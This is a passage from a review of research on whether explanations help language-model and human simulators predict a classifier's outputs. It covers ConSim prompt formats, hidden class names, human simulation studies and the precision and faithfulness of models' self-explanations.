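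Llama showed the opposite pattern and did best with examples and no explanations. Poché and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because it was the least capable of the four. But excluding a simulator after seeing that its results differ from the others' would make the results look more consistent than they are.

### How a simulator can score 0.7 without explanations

The scores above 0.7 that simulators reached with only a task description and class names required them to match at least 40% of the task model's errors. To see why, suppose a simulator matches a share $a$ of the task model's correct outputs and a share $b$ of its errors. Because the samples contain equal numbers of both, its score is:

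$$\text{score}=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

Even if the simulator matches every correct output ($a=1$), it must also match 40% of the model's errors ($b=0.4$) to score 0.7. To match an error, it must choose the same wrong label as the model.

Random mistakes cannot produce such a score. A simulator that misclassified the same share $e$ of texts in both halves would match $1-e$ of the task model's correct outputs and at most $e$ of its errors, so it would score at most 0.5. To reach 0.7, its error rate has to be at least 40 percentage points higher on the texts that the task model got wrong. Some of those texts are probably ambiguous. Others may be mislabeled in the dataset, so a sensible answer from both models counts as a shared error.

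On IMDb film reviews, all four simulators agreed with the true labels more than 90% of the time when given only the task description and class names. Across all prompts, they matched the task model only 45% to 53% of the time. They seem to have classified the reviews themselves, which gives a score of about 0.5 on a balanced sample.

Poché and colleagues' shortcut hypothesis is that a simulator predicts mainly from its prior knowledge of the task, and that explanations change its predictions only slightly. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 gave the same answer about 85% of the time. Averaged over the four simulators, any two prompts also led to the same prediction in 77% to 90% of cases, even when one had no examples or explanations.

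These figures mean that at least 10% of predictions still changed between prompts, even though the gains were only one to three points. Many of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Some were probably random, since repeated runs of the same baseline prompt did not always agree.

The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, where the classes are hard to tell apart. One subset consists of anger, annoyance and neutral, and another of admiration, approval and caring. The task model's F1 score on this dataset was 0.541, and simulators given no explanations also did worse here than on other datasets. This fits the shortcut hypothesis, because a simulator that cannot easily classify the text can benefit more from information in the prompt about the task model. Simulators also had more room to improve on this dataset, so a larger gain does not prove that these explanations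 were better.

### The effect of the prompt format

The original *ConSim* prompt puts the learning texts, the concept contributions and the task model's outputs in separate blocks, followed by a request for all 20 predictions at once. Poché and colleagues tried a new format that keeps each text with its output and explanation, replaces the plus and minus signs with words such as "Supportive", and requires only one prediction at a time.

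With Qwen as the simulator, the new format raised scores for eight of ten prompt types, lowered them for one, and made no significant difference for the other. Scores also rose for the prompt with examples but no explanations, so part of the improvement did not come from conveying the explanations better. The effect also varied by dataset, and the new format did significantly better in 26 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in seven. Because the new format combined all three changes, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

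The rankings were more stable than the scores, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two formats. That figure probably overstates the stability, because it covers matched configurations from different datasets, and a dataset that is easy in one format will usually be easy in the other. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break the vectors down into concepts, came first among the extraction methods in both formats, which is more direct evidence of stability. Rankings were less stable in Sun and colleagues' work with BERT, where switching from symbols to appended text often changed which kind of explanation did best.

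Poché and colleagues also told the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", but scores generally fell. The simulator is therefore unlikely to take the shortcut only because it misunderstands the task, or at least a clearer instruction does not fix the problem.

### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* tries to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with neutral labels, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". The simulator then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations, because recognising a surgeon's biography is no longer enough. With these labels, explanations did clearly improve GPT-4o-mini's predictions.

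But an explanation can help here by revealing what the labels mean, without giving any information about how the task model works. To test this, Poché and colleagues built a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each class's only concept is its name, so the explanation of "Class_0" is "surgeon".

This baseline beat every concept method tested. With Qwen as the simulator, it scored 13.8 percentage points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than sparse autoencoders, the best of those methods. When the class names were visible, the baseline differed from no explanation by 0.2 points, which was not significant.

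Sparse autoencoders gave a gain of 11.6 points when the class names were hidden, compared with no more than about 2 points when they were visible. Much of the larger gain may come from concepts revealing which class each hidden label stands for. For example, one sparse autoencoder concept for "dentist" consists of words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which identify the class almost as well as its name. The comparison does not show exactly how much of the gain comes from this, since a concept can identify a class and also describe something specific to the task model.

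This translation is especially valuable because half of the texts are sampled from those the task model misclassified, so the examples are a poor guide to what the labels mean. On film reviews, if the errors fall evenly on both classes, each neutral label will appear on roughly as many positive reviews as negative ones.

Removing class names from the explanations would not be enough, because synonyms and related words would still reveal them. LAS would not detect this leak, since it checks whether an explanation reveals the output for its own input, and here the explanation reveals what a label means.

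### Uninformative explanations or unused ones

Poché and colleagues do not settle why the gains are small. The explanations may contain little information that the simulator did not already have, or the simulator may fail to use relevant information because classifying the text directly is easier.

They think a shared weakness of the protocol is more likely than separate failures of concepts, attributions and rationales. That argument is weakest for the rationales. A separate language model wrote them without access to the task model's internal computation, so there was little reason to expect them to reveal how it worked, and their failure to help is what we would expect under the first reading.

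Another of their examples fits both readings. For a BIOS subset with dentists, physicians and surgeons, sparse autoencoders produced the sensible dental concept quoted above, while SVD contrasted "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods scored 0.712 on average. Simulators may have ignored the difference, but the better concept conveyed only that dentists work with teeth, which did not help them predict when the task model would mistake a dentist for a physician.

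The other evidence shows that simulators can use explanations when prior knowledge is not enough. GPT-4 used them to predict the artificial formula in *ALMANACS*, and Qwen used them when classes-as-concepts revealed the hidden labels. It is unclear whether simulators also use explanations when they could answer without them. A direct test would give the task model a known flaw, such as a preference for "dentist" whenever a biography mentions India, and describe that flaw correctly in the prompt. If simulators still predicted the true occupation for those biographies, they would be ignoring useful information.

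Poché and colleagues tested only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might behave differently. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as substitutes for human participants. On BIOS, the models were already so accurate without explanations that explanations could improve their accuracy only slightly. The models were predicting the true occupation rather than a task model's output, but the result suggests that stronger simulators will be even more able to predict without using the explanation.

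Kenny and colleagues avoided this in another experiment by using invented data with meaningless feature names and random rules. In a study with people, participants had done best with counterfactual explanations, second best with causal ones, and worst with none. Eight of the 14 models reproduced that order. Three conditions have six possible orders, so about two or three models would match by chance, although the models' results are not fully independent.

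Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the task model's errors in the test, adding a baseline that only leaks the labels, and choosing new or difficult tasks that simulators cannot solve from prior knowledge. They also recommend several simulators, preferably strong ones, and enough samples to report effect sizes and statistical significance for each. Task choice probably matters most, because filling half of each sample with errors did not stop the shortcut, and stronger simulators will be able to solve more familiar tasks on their own.

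## Whether explanations help people predict outputs

People, like prompted language models, can often predict a classifier's output by doing its task themselves. Most human studies that control for this ability have found no clear gain from explanations, but on a few tasks explanations have helped considerably.

### How a human study works

A typical study starts with a learning phase, in which participants see inputs together with the task model's outputs and, in some conditions, explanations. In the test phase, they predict the model's outputs on new inputs. There are two common ways to measure the simulation gain:

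- In a control-group design, some people learn with explanations and others without, and the experimenter compares their test scores.
- In a before-and-after design, the same people take the test twice, first without explanations and then with them.

The second design needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. But people may improve with practice or get tired, and comparing their scores before and after cannot separate those effects from the effect of the explanations.

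Experimenters usually hide explanations during the test phase to prevent label leakage, as in the train-time design for trained simulators. LIME, for example, displays an estimate of the model's output, which participants could copy. But hiding explanations means participants have to remember what they learned. Counterfactual tests can keep the explanation in view because it concerns the original input, not the changed one.

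Many studies also balance the inputs so that the task model is wrong on half of them. A few include a group that sees irrelevant highlights, in case any highlighting makes people pay more attention.

### Five methods on text and tabular data

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a before-and-after study with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They recruited 32 students, excluded three and tested ten of the others twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

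Besides LIME, they tested four kinds of explanation:

- Anchor states conditions, such as the presence of a word, under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype explanations show the most similar case the model knows. They require a classifier of their own, so these participants were predicting a different task model.
- Decision-boundary explanations show a series of edits that would change the output.
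- Composite explanations combine the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with statistically significant changes in bold. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

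| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The two significant results are weak evidence, because one in 20 comparisons would fall below the 5% threshold by chance. The other results don't rule out useful gains, since their margins of error are about 8 to 13 points.

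All five changes in counterfactual scores are positive, while four of the five changes in forward scores are close to zero or negative. Seeing the explanation while predicting may have helped, as Hase and Bansal suggest for prototypes. But answering the same questions a second time could also have raised all five counterfactual scores, and no group repeated the test without explanations.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail to help people predict the output for a changed input. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. An edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output became negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were correct. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output, so readers couldn't infer from it what the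 model would do without that word. LIME had given all three replaced words weights too small to suggest that the output would change.

### Learning from the model's outputs

People can learn a lot about a model just by seeing its outputs. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a model that answers questions about images. Each of 280 crowdworkers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images, 50 for learning and 50 for the test. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

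During the learning phase, some participants found out after each prediction what the model had done. This feedback raised test accuracy from 62.7% to 75.8% for predicting whether the model was correct, and from 21.3% to 51.1% for predicting its answer. Always choosing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.4%, so participants with feedback had learned more than which answers were most common. The model's errors often followed patterns. For example, it tended to answer "no" to the question about rain whatever the image showed, and it sometimes gave the dominant colour in the picture when asked about the colour of a small object.

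Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve people's predictions of the model's outputs. The explanations were a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden, and two kinds of heatmap over the image. The researchers tried showing them only during learning, only during the test, and in both phases.

The confidence charts probably contained too little information. A small neural network trained to predict the model's failures from the same five numbers scored 61.4%, while always guessing "correct" would have scored 58.3%. The heatmaps were more informative. A network given the question and one kind of heatmap, Grad-CAM, scored 73.1%, compared with 65% for a network given the question and general image features. But participants with feedback already scored 75.8% without any explanation, so the heatmaps may have given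 them little new information.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) also let participants experiment with the model. The models distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with almost 90% accuracy, while people manage only about 60%. For each review, the 173 crowdworkers first guessed the model's output, then tried to lower its confidence by editing the text. They saw the output and confidence update as they edited. On the 20 training reviews, most groups also saw highlights on important words, which updated too. After every two training reviews, participants saw a test review without highlights. On average, each person tried about 225 versions of the 30 reviews.

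The explanations for BERT included word weights from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT's outputs. One group also received a list of the 20 words this linear model associated most strongly with each class.

| Task model | Explanation | Outputs predicted correctly | Test reviews on which editing changed the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 15.0% |
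| | Word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| | Word weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| | Word weights and word list from the imitation | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the differences in prediction accuracy was significant. The figures may understate a gain because they include participants' guesses on the training reviews, some of which they made before seeing any explanations. Even so, the result for logistic regression is surprising, because the highlights showed the actual weights the model used. Participants could learn that certain words count towards "fake" and still be unable to estimate the output, which depends on a weighted sum over every word in the review. This fits Lipton's point that large linear models are not simulatable.

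To change a model's output by editing a review, people only need to know a few influential words. Participants with the word list changed BERT's output on 31.6% of the test reviews, significantly more than the control group's 12.4%. An explanation can therefore teach people something true and useful about a model without improving their predictions.

### Tasks where explanations helped

The clearest gains for human simulators come from image classification. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 crowdworkers for a control-group study on three tasks:

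- telling huskies from wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background (snow or grass) and not the animal
- telling apart leaves from two plant families that people could not distinguish by shape
- telling kit foxes from red foxes, a pair that a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses

Participants studied five images with the task model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. One group received heatmaps that marked visually striking areas and were unrelated to the classifier. About 30 people in each condition passed the screening. In the first and third tasks, the model was wrong on half of the images.

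Colin and colleagues divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them. Converted to simulation gains in percentage points and averaged over the three tests, their results are:

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy with no heatmap* | *61.6%* | *75.2%* | *59.9%* |
| Unrelated to the classifier | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | **+9.6** | +0.1 |
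| Gradient × input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | **+8.3** | −1.3 |
| SmoothGrad | **+12.4** | **+9.8** | −4.4 |
| Occlusion | **+13.3** | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| Grad-CAM | **+20.9** | +7.4 | −6.3 |

Bold marks the methods that did significantly better than no heatmap. Only SmoothGrad did so on two tasks, and no method did on the fox task. The unrelated heatmaps slightly raised accuracy on the leaf task, although Colin and colleagues infer from them that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results with unrelated heatmaps do show that highlighting alone cannot account for the large gains.

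*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar protocol with 465 participants and explanations that identify visual concepts. For the foxes, again, no group with explanations beat the group without them. But the group without explanations was right 84% to 89% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% in the earlier study, so there was much less room for improvement.

Two studies from 2026 kept explanations visible during the test. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted the outputs of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. The explanation was a small decision tree, a set of linear weights or, for one group, a mixture of the two. Participants predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine when they could see the tree, and 63.9% for both when they had to remember it.

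Hiding the weights made no significant difference for people who had learned them. The better explanation depended on the data. On the mushroom data, with explanations in view, participants were 78.7% accurate with the tree and 65.6% accurate with the weights. On the wine data, when they worked from memory, they were 63.9% accurate with the tree and 72.3% accurate with the weights. In a counterfactual test on the wine data, participants had to change one attribute so that the network's output would change. They succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% of the time with trees.

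These are not simulation gains, because every participant had seen explanations on other trials. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also chose the inputs so that the tree or weights matched the network's output 90% of the time. A person who applied the explanation without error would therefore score 90% without knowing anything else about the network, so the results mostly measure how well people can read or remember a small model.

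In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 participants explanations during the test without revealing the answer. Participants saw a jagged curve, which a simulated classifier assigned to one class if it contained a particular peak and to the other if it contained a dip. A heatmap marked where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a dip. The researchers varied the explanation's quality by shifting the highlighted region away from the feature.

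| Overlap with the true region | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Chance accuracy was 50%. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, and detecting an effect that small would need a larger study. Accuracy also varied widely between people. With perfectly placed heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants scored 80% or more, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule correctly afterwards, so people can predict a model's outputs accurately without being able to say what it is doing.

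### What separates the gains from the null results

The three image tasks allow the best comparison because they used the same procedure. People's accuracy without help does not explain why the results differed. It was low for both the huskies and the foxes, at about 60%, yet Grad-CAM raised it by 21 points for one and lowered it by 6 for the other.

Whether the task is hard for people also doesn't seem to matter much. Most people can't identify plant families from leaves or spot fake hotel reviews, but explanations helped people predict the model's outputs only in the leaf task.

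The kind of rule the model follows explains more of the pattern. The husky classifier's errors had a single cause, snow, and a participant who noticed that the heatmap highlighted it could predict the outputs for new images, including the wrong ones. The review classifiers combined many weak clues from individual words, which are hard for people to remember and add up.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox heatmaps showed people where to look but not what to look for. When the ears of both species are highlighted, people still can't tell which ear shape the model associates with which species. This fits their finding that methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But they measured this on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, so the hypothesis is plausible but not established.

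Explanations do not always help when a model's errors follow a pattern, because people may find the pattern on their own. The participants who predicted answers about images saw 50 examples of the same question with feedback, and explanations did not improve their predictions. Colin's participants saw at most 15 examples. Those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the husky classifier's outputs after five images, while those without heatmaps predicted 62.9% after 15. As with Pruthi and colleagues' trained simulators, explanations may help partly by reducing the number of examples people need.

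On this account, explanations should help most when a model follows a simple rule that people would be slow to find themselves. None of these studies tested this directly by varying how regular the model's errors were while keeping the task the same. Baer and colleagues propose a related experiment that would vary the model's accuracy and the explanation's correctness separately.

The null results also don't rule out small gains. With 30 people per group and 21 predictions each, the margin of error for a difference between groups is at least 5 points, before allowing for variation between people. Trained simulators typically gain 2 to 4 points from explanations on text, and a human study of this size would probably miss an effect that small.

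### Whether ratings predict the benefit

Explanations that people rate highly do not always help them much in predicting a model's outputs, though ratings take much less work to collect than prediction tests. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and composite explanations received the highest ratings for both text and tabular data. For tabular data, LIME improved predictions the most, by 11.3 points, but composite explanations improved them by only 0.3. For text, LIME had the highest rating and improved predictions by 1.0 point.

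Individual ratings were no better a guide to accuracy. In the counterfactual test, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for text and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for tabular data. Hase and Bansal stress that this does not prove there is no relationship. At the top of either range, accuracy would be about 15 points higher for a rating of 6 than for a rating of 3, so ratings would be quite informative.

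Baer and colleagues found that as heatmap placement worsened, participants' sense of understanding declined less than their accuracy in predicting the model's outputs. With perfectly placed heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group's accuracy was barely above chance. Self-reports can therefore overstate how well people can predict a model.

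Ratings correlated with accuracy when heatmaps were perfectly placed (0.28 to 0.43 across five questions), but most correlations were near zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings are informative only when explanations are fully correct. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, however, participants differed little in real ability, so ratings had little to predict. Guessing alone on 20 questions produces a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the observed values were 13.1 and 12.5. The 85% group is better evidence for their conclusion because its scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points, and most of its ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy.

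Both studies compare ratings with how accurately people predicted, not with how much the explanations improved their accuracy. A capable participant may predict well and give high ratings without needing the explanation. To test whether ratings identify helpful explanations, researchers would have to compare ratings with improvements in accuracy across many methods and tasks. Hase and Bansal tested only five methods, which is too few, and Baer and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations.

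## Predicting answers to changed inputs from a model's own explanation

Most explanations in these human studies came from attribution methods. A language model can also explain its own answer in ordinary sentences, either by writing its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation).

Label leakage makes forward simulation a poor test of such self-explanations, because they usually state the answer. When the question changes, the stated answer helps much less, and the simulator needs a reason that also applies to the new question. Chen and colleagues add that nobody can learn how a model behaves by reading a separate explanation for every input, so a useful explanation has to apply to other inputs too.

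If the changed question resembles the original, the simulator can often succeed by repeating the model's original answer. A fair baseline therefore has to include that answer and withhold only the explanation.

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues describe what a reader learns from an explanation as a mental model, meaning a set of expectations about the task model's other outputs. For an input $x$ with explanation $e_x$, they write it as a function from inputs to outputs:

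$$h_{e_x}: X \to O \cup \{\bot\}$$

For a new input $x'$, the value $h_{e_x}(x')$ is the output the reader expects, or $\bot$ if the explanation gives no basis for an expectation. Such an input is unsimulatable, and Chen and colleagues leave it out of the score.

They prompt GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write new questions that the explanation should help with, then keep the set $C^*$ of simulatable ones. Precision is the share of these on which the reader's expectation matches the task model's actual output $o_{x'}$:

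$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbb{1}[h_{e_x}(x')=o_{x'}]$$

Generality measures how varied the simulatable questions are. It is one minus their average pairwise similarity $\alpha$:

$$\text{generality} = 1-\frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x'\neq x''}\alpha(x',x'')$$

Jaccard similarity, one of the three similarity measures, is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two, excluding common function words.

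In the eagle example, the model explained its answer by claiming that all birds can fly. The experimenter could also ask "Can sparrows fly?" and the same question about pigeons, penguins, ostriches and bats. A reader will expect "yes" for the four birds. The explanation does not cover bats, so that question is unsimulatable. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and pigeons and "no" for penguins and ostriches, precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%. If it answers "yes" for all four, precision is 100%, even though the explanation and two of the answers are false. Any two of the four questions share one word, "fly", out of three, so their similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3.

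People often disagree about what an explanation implies. One model answered that a monkey would not outlive a human, and its explanation compared their average lifespans. Some annotators thought they could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", and others did not. Chen and colleagues therefore asked annotators whether the explanation logically entails an answer, and let them fill in missing facts from common sense.

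This rule makes precision depend partly on shared knowledge. A model that has not learned that penguins are birds could answer "no" for penguins without contradicting its explanation, but its precision would fall. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to another of the original study's questions for this reason. A model had explained that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The new question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader cannot predict the model's answer without knowing what it would give as the weight of a dollar bill.

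### Precise explanations and plausible ones

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. In Stanford Human Preference (SHP), the model picks which of two responses to a post people preferred. People acted as simulators for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 did so for SHP. The table shows precision in per cent:

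| Task model and explanation | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise on both tasks. Chain-of-thought explanations had no clear advantage, although the model writes them before it answers, so they could influence the answer.

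Chen and colleagues consider a precision of about 80% low for yes/no questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it would be hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

These accuracies were measured with an explanation, and the study had no condition without one, so it did not measure a simulation gain. The task models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If they did about as well on the new questions, a reader who knew all the right answers and gave them as predictions would match the models' answers roughly 76% of the time without any explanation.

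A control condition shows that the explanations affected readers' expectations. When Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Precision had almost no relation to plausibility. People rated four explanations of each answer for factual correctness and coherence, and these ratings had an average correlation of about 0.02 with precision. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so Chen and colleagues argue that noisy ratings cannot account for the result. But they generated ten new questions per StrategyQA explanation, and only about 59% were simulatable. Each precision score therefore came from about six predictions, and the resulting noise would weaken any correlation. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that training models to write explanations people like will make those explanations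 more precise.

### The gain over the original answer

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline, in which the simulator sees the task model's original answer but no explanation. They divide the simulation gain by the largest gain possible and call the result normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

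NSG is the net share of the simulator's errors that the explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% gives an NSG of 33%.

Mayne and colleagues also took their changed inputs from real data. Earlier researchers had inserted random words or let a language model edit the text freely, which can produce incoherent cases, such as patients with contradictory medical details. Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets of structured records, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. They turned each record into a short description and paired it with another record that differed in at most two features. For example, a pair might be two heart patients whose records differ only in age.

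This gave 7,000 pairs, on which they tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. On average across five simulators, self-explanations improved predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen 3 models had higher scores, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations did not help at all.

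Mayne and colleagues call explanations that misled all five simulators highly misleading, and report rates from about 6% to 15%, with the highest rates for the smallest models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

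A model that answers inconsistently will also cause some wrong predictions, however good its explanations are. To estimate this effect, Mayne and colleagues sampled Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B repeatedly and calculated the NSG of a simulator that always predicted the most likely answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma, compared with measured values of about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

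### Explanations written by another model

A plausible explanation might help a simulator even if it was written without any information about the task model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original input.

| Task model's family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's | Share of the gain that remains |
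|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and the confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to how they reach decisions. But about nine-tenths of the gain remains when another model writes the explanation. The self-explanation advantage is also smaller in plain accuracy. With a baseline of 70%, a 3-point difference in NSG is 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

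Any capable model must therefore be able to supply much of the information that helps the simulator, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease. Models that give the same answer may also have reached it in similar ways, which would make their explanations interchangeable.

### Unexpected behaviour on open-ended prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that ordinary self-explanations did not improve predictions of a model's answers to changed prompts. They studied how models respond to real user requests. Their automated pipeline samples 30 responses to each prompt and has an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

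In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to build claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim is true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims come from edits the investigator had thought worth trying, so they are not obviously wrong.

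Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged claims about Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. They read the whole conversation, with or without the Qwen model's explanation of its behaviour. Without special training, neither model's explanations improved the simulators' judgements.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the different tasks may explain the conflict with Mayne and colleagues, but they did not test this. The wide range of NSG across Mayne's datasets makes it plausible, and the two sets of tasks differ in several relevant ways:

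- A patient record has a limited number of features, so an explanation that names the important ones will often cover whatever changes. There are far more ways to edit a long prompt, and an explanation may not address the edit in question.
- The pipeline selects behaviour that surprised the investigator. General knowledge, which seems to provide most of the gain on structured records, is less useful for explaining a surprising mistake.
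- Mayne's baseline simulator saw only the task model's answer, while Karvonen's saw its full response, which may already contain many of the clues an explanation would provide.

Weak task models are unlikely to explain why Karvonen's simulators gained nothing, because Mayne and colleagues found gains even for Qwen3-0.6B. Overly capable simulators are also an unlikely cause, since even the weakest of Karvonen's five gained nothing. Simulators that read the full conversation still had room to improve. With Qwen3-8B as the task model, a simulator that read only the conversation ranked a true claim above a false one about 81% of the time, where chance is 50%.

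Karvonen and colleagues also gave simulators three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. Like self-explanations, none of these tools improved predictions. They often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

The tasks differed in both their prompts and how researchers selected the behaviour, and these differences therefore probably explain much of the conflict. Researchers could separate the two factors by asking for explanations of surprising decisions about patient records, or of ordinary responses to open-ended prompts.

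The two studies also reached different results on privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The study tested trained predictions rather than written explanations, so its result does not directly contradict the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found.

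### How the experimenter changes the question

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the explanations fixed and varied the new questions. They again used StrategyQA, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B as task models. Language models wrote some of the new questions freely, and the others followed four recipes:

- A presupposition flip changes a background condition, for example by asking whether Mount Fuji would still rise above the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher.
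- Lexical substitution replaces a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
- Scalar adjustment changes the strength of a word, such as "all" to "some".
- Contextualisation adds a relevant fact to the question.

Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to these questions, with 100 predictions per question type in each condition:

| New questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
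|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% |
| Contextualisation | 76% | 82% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% |

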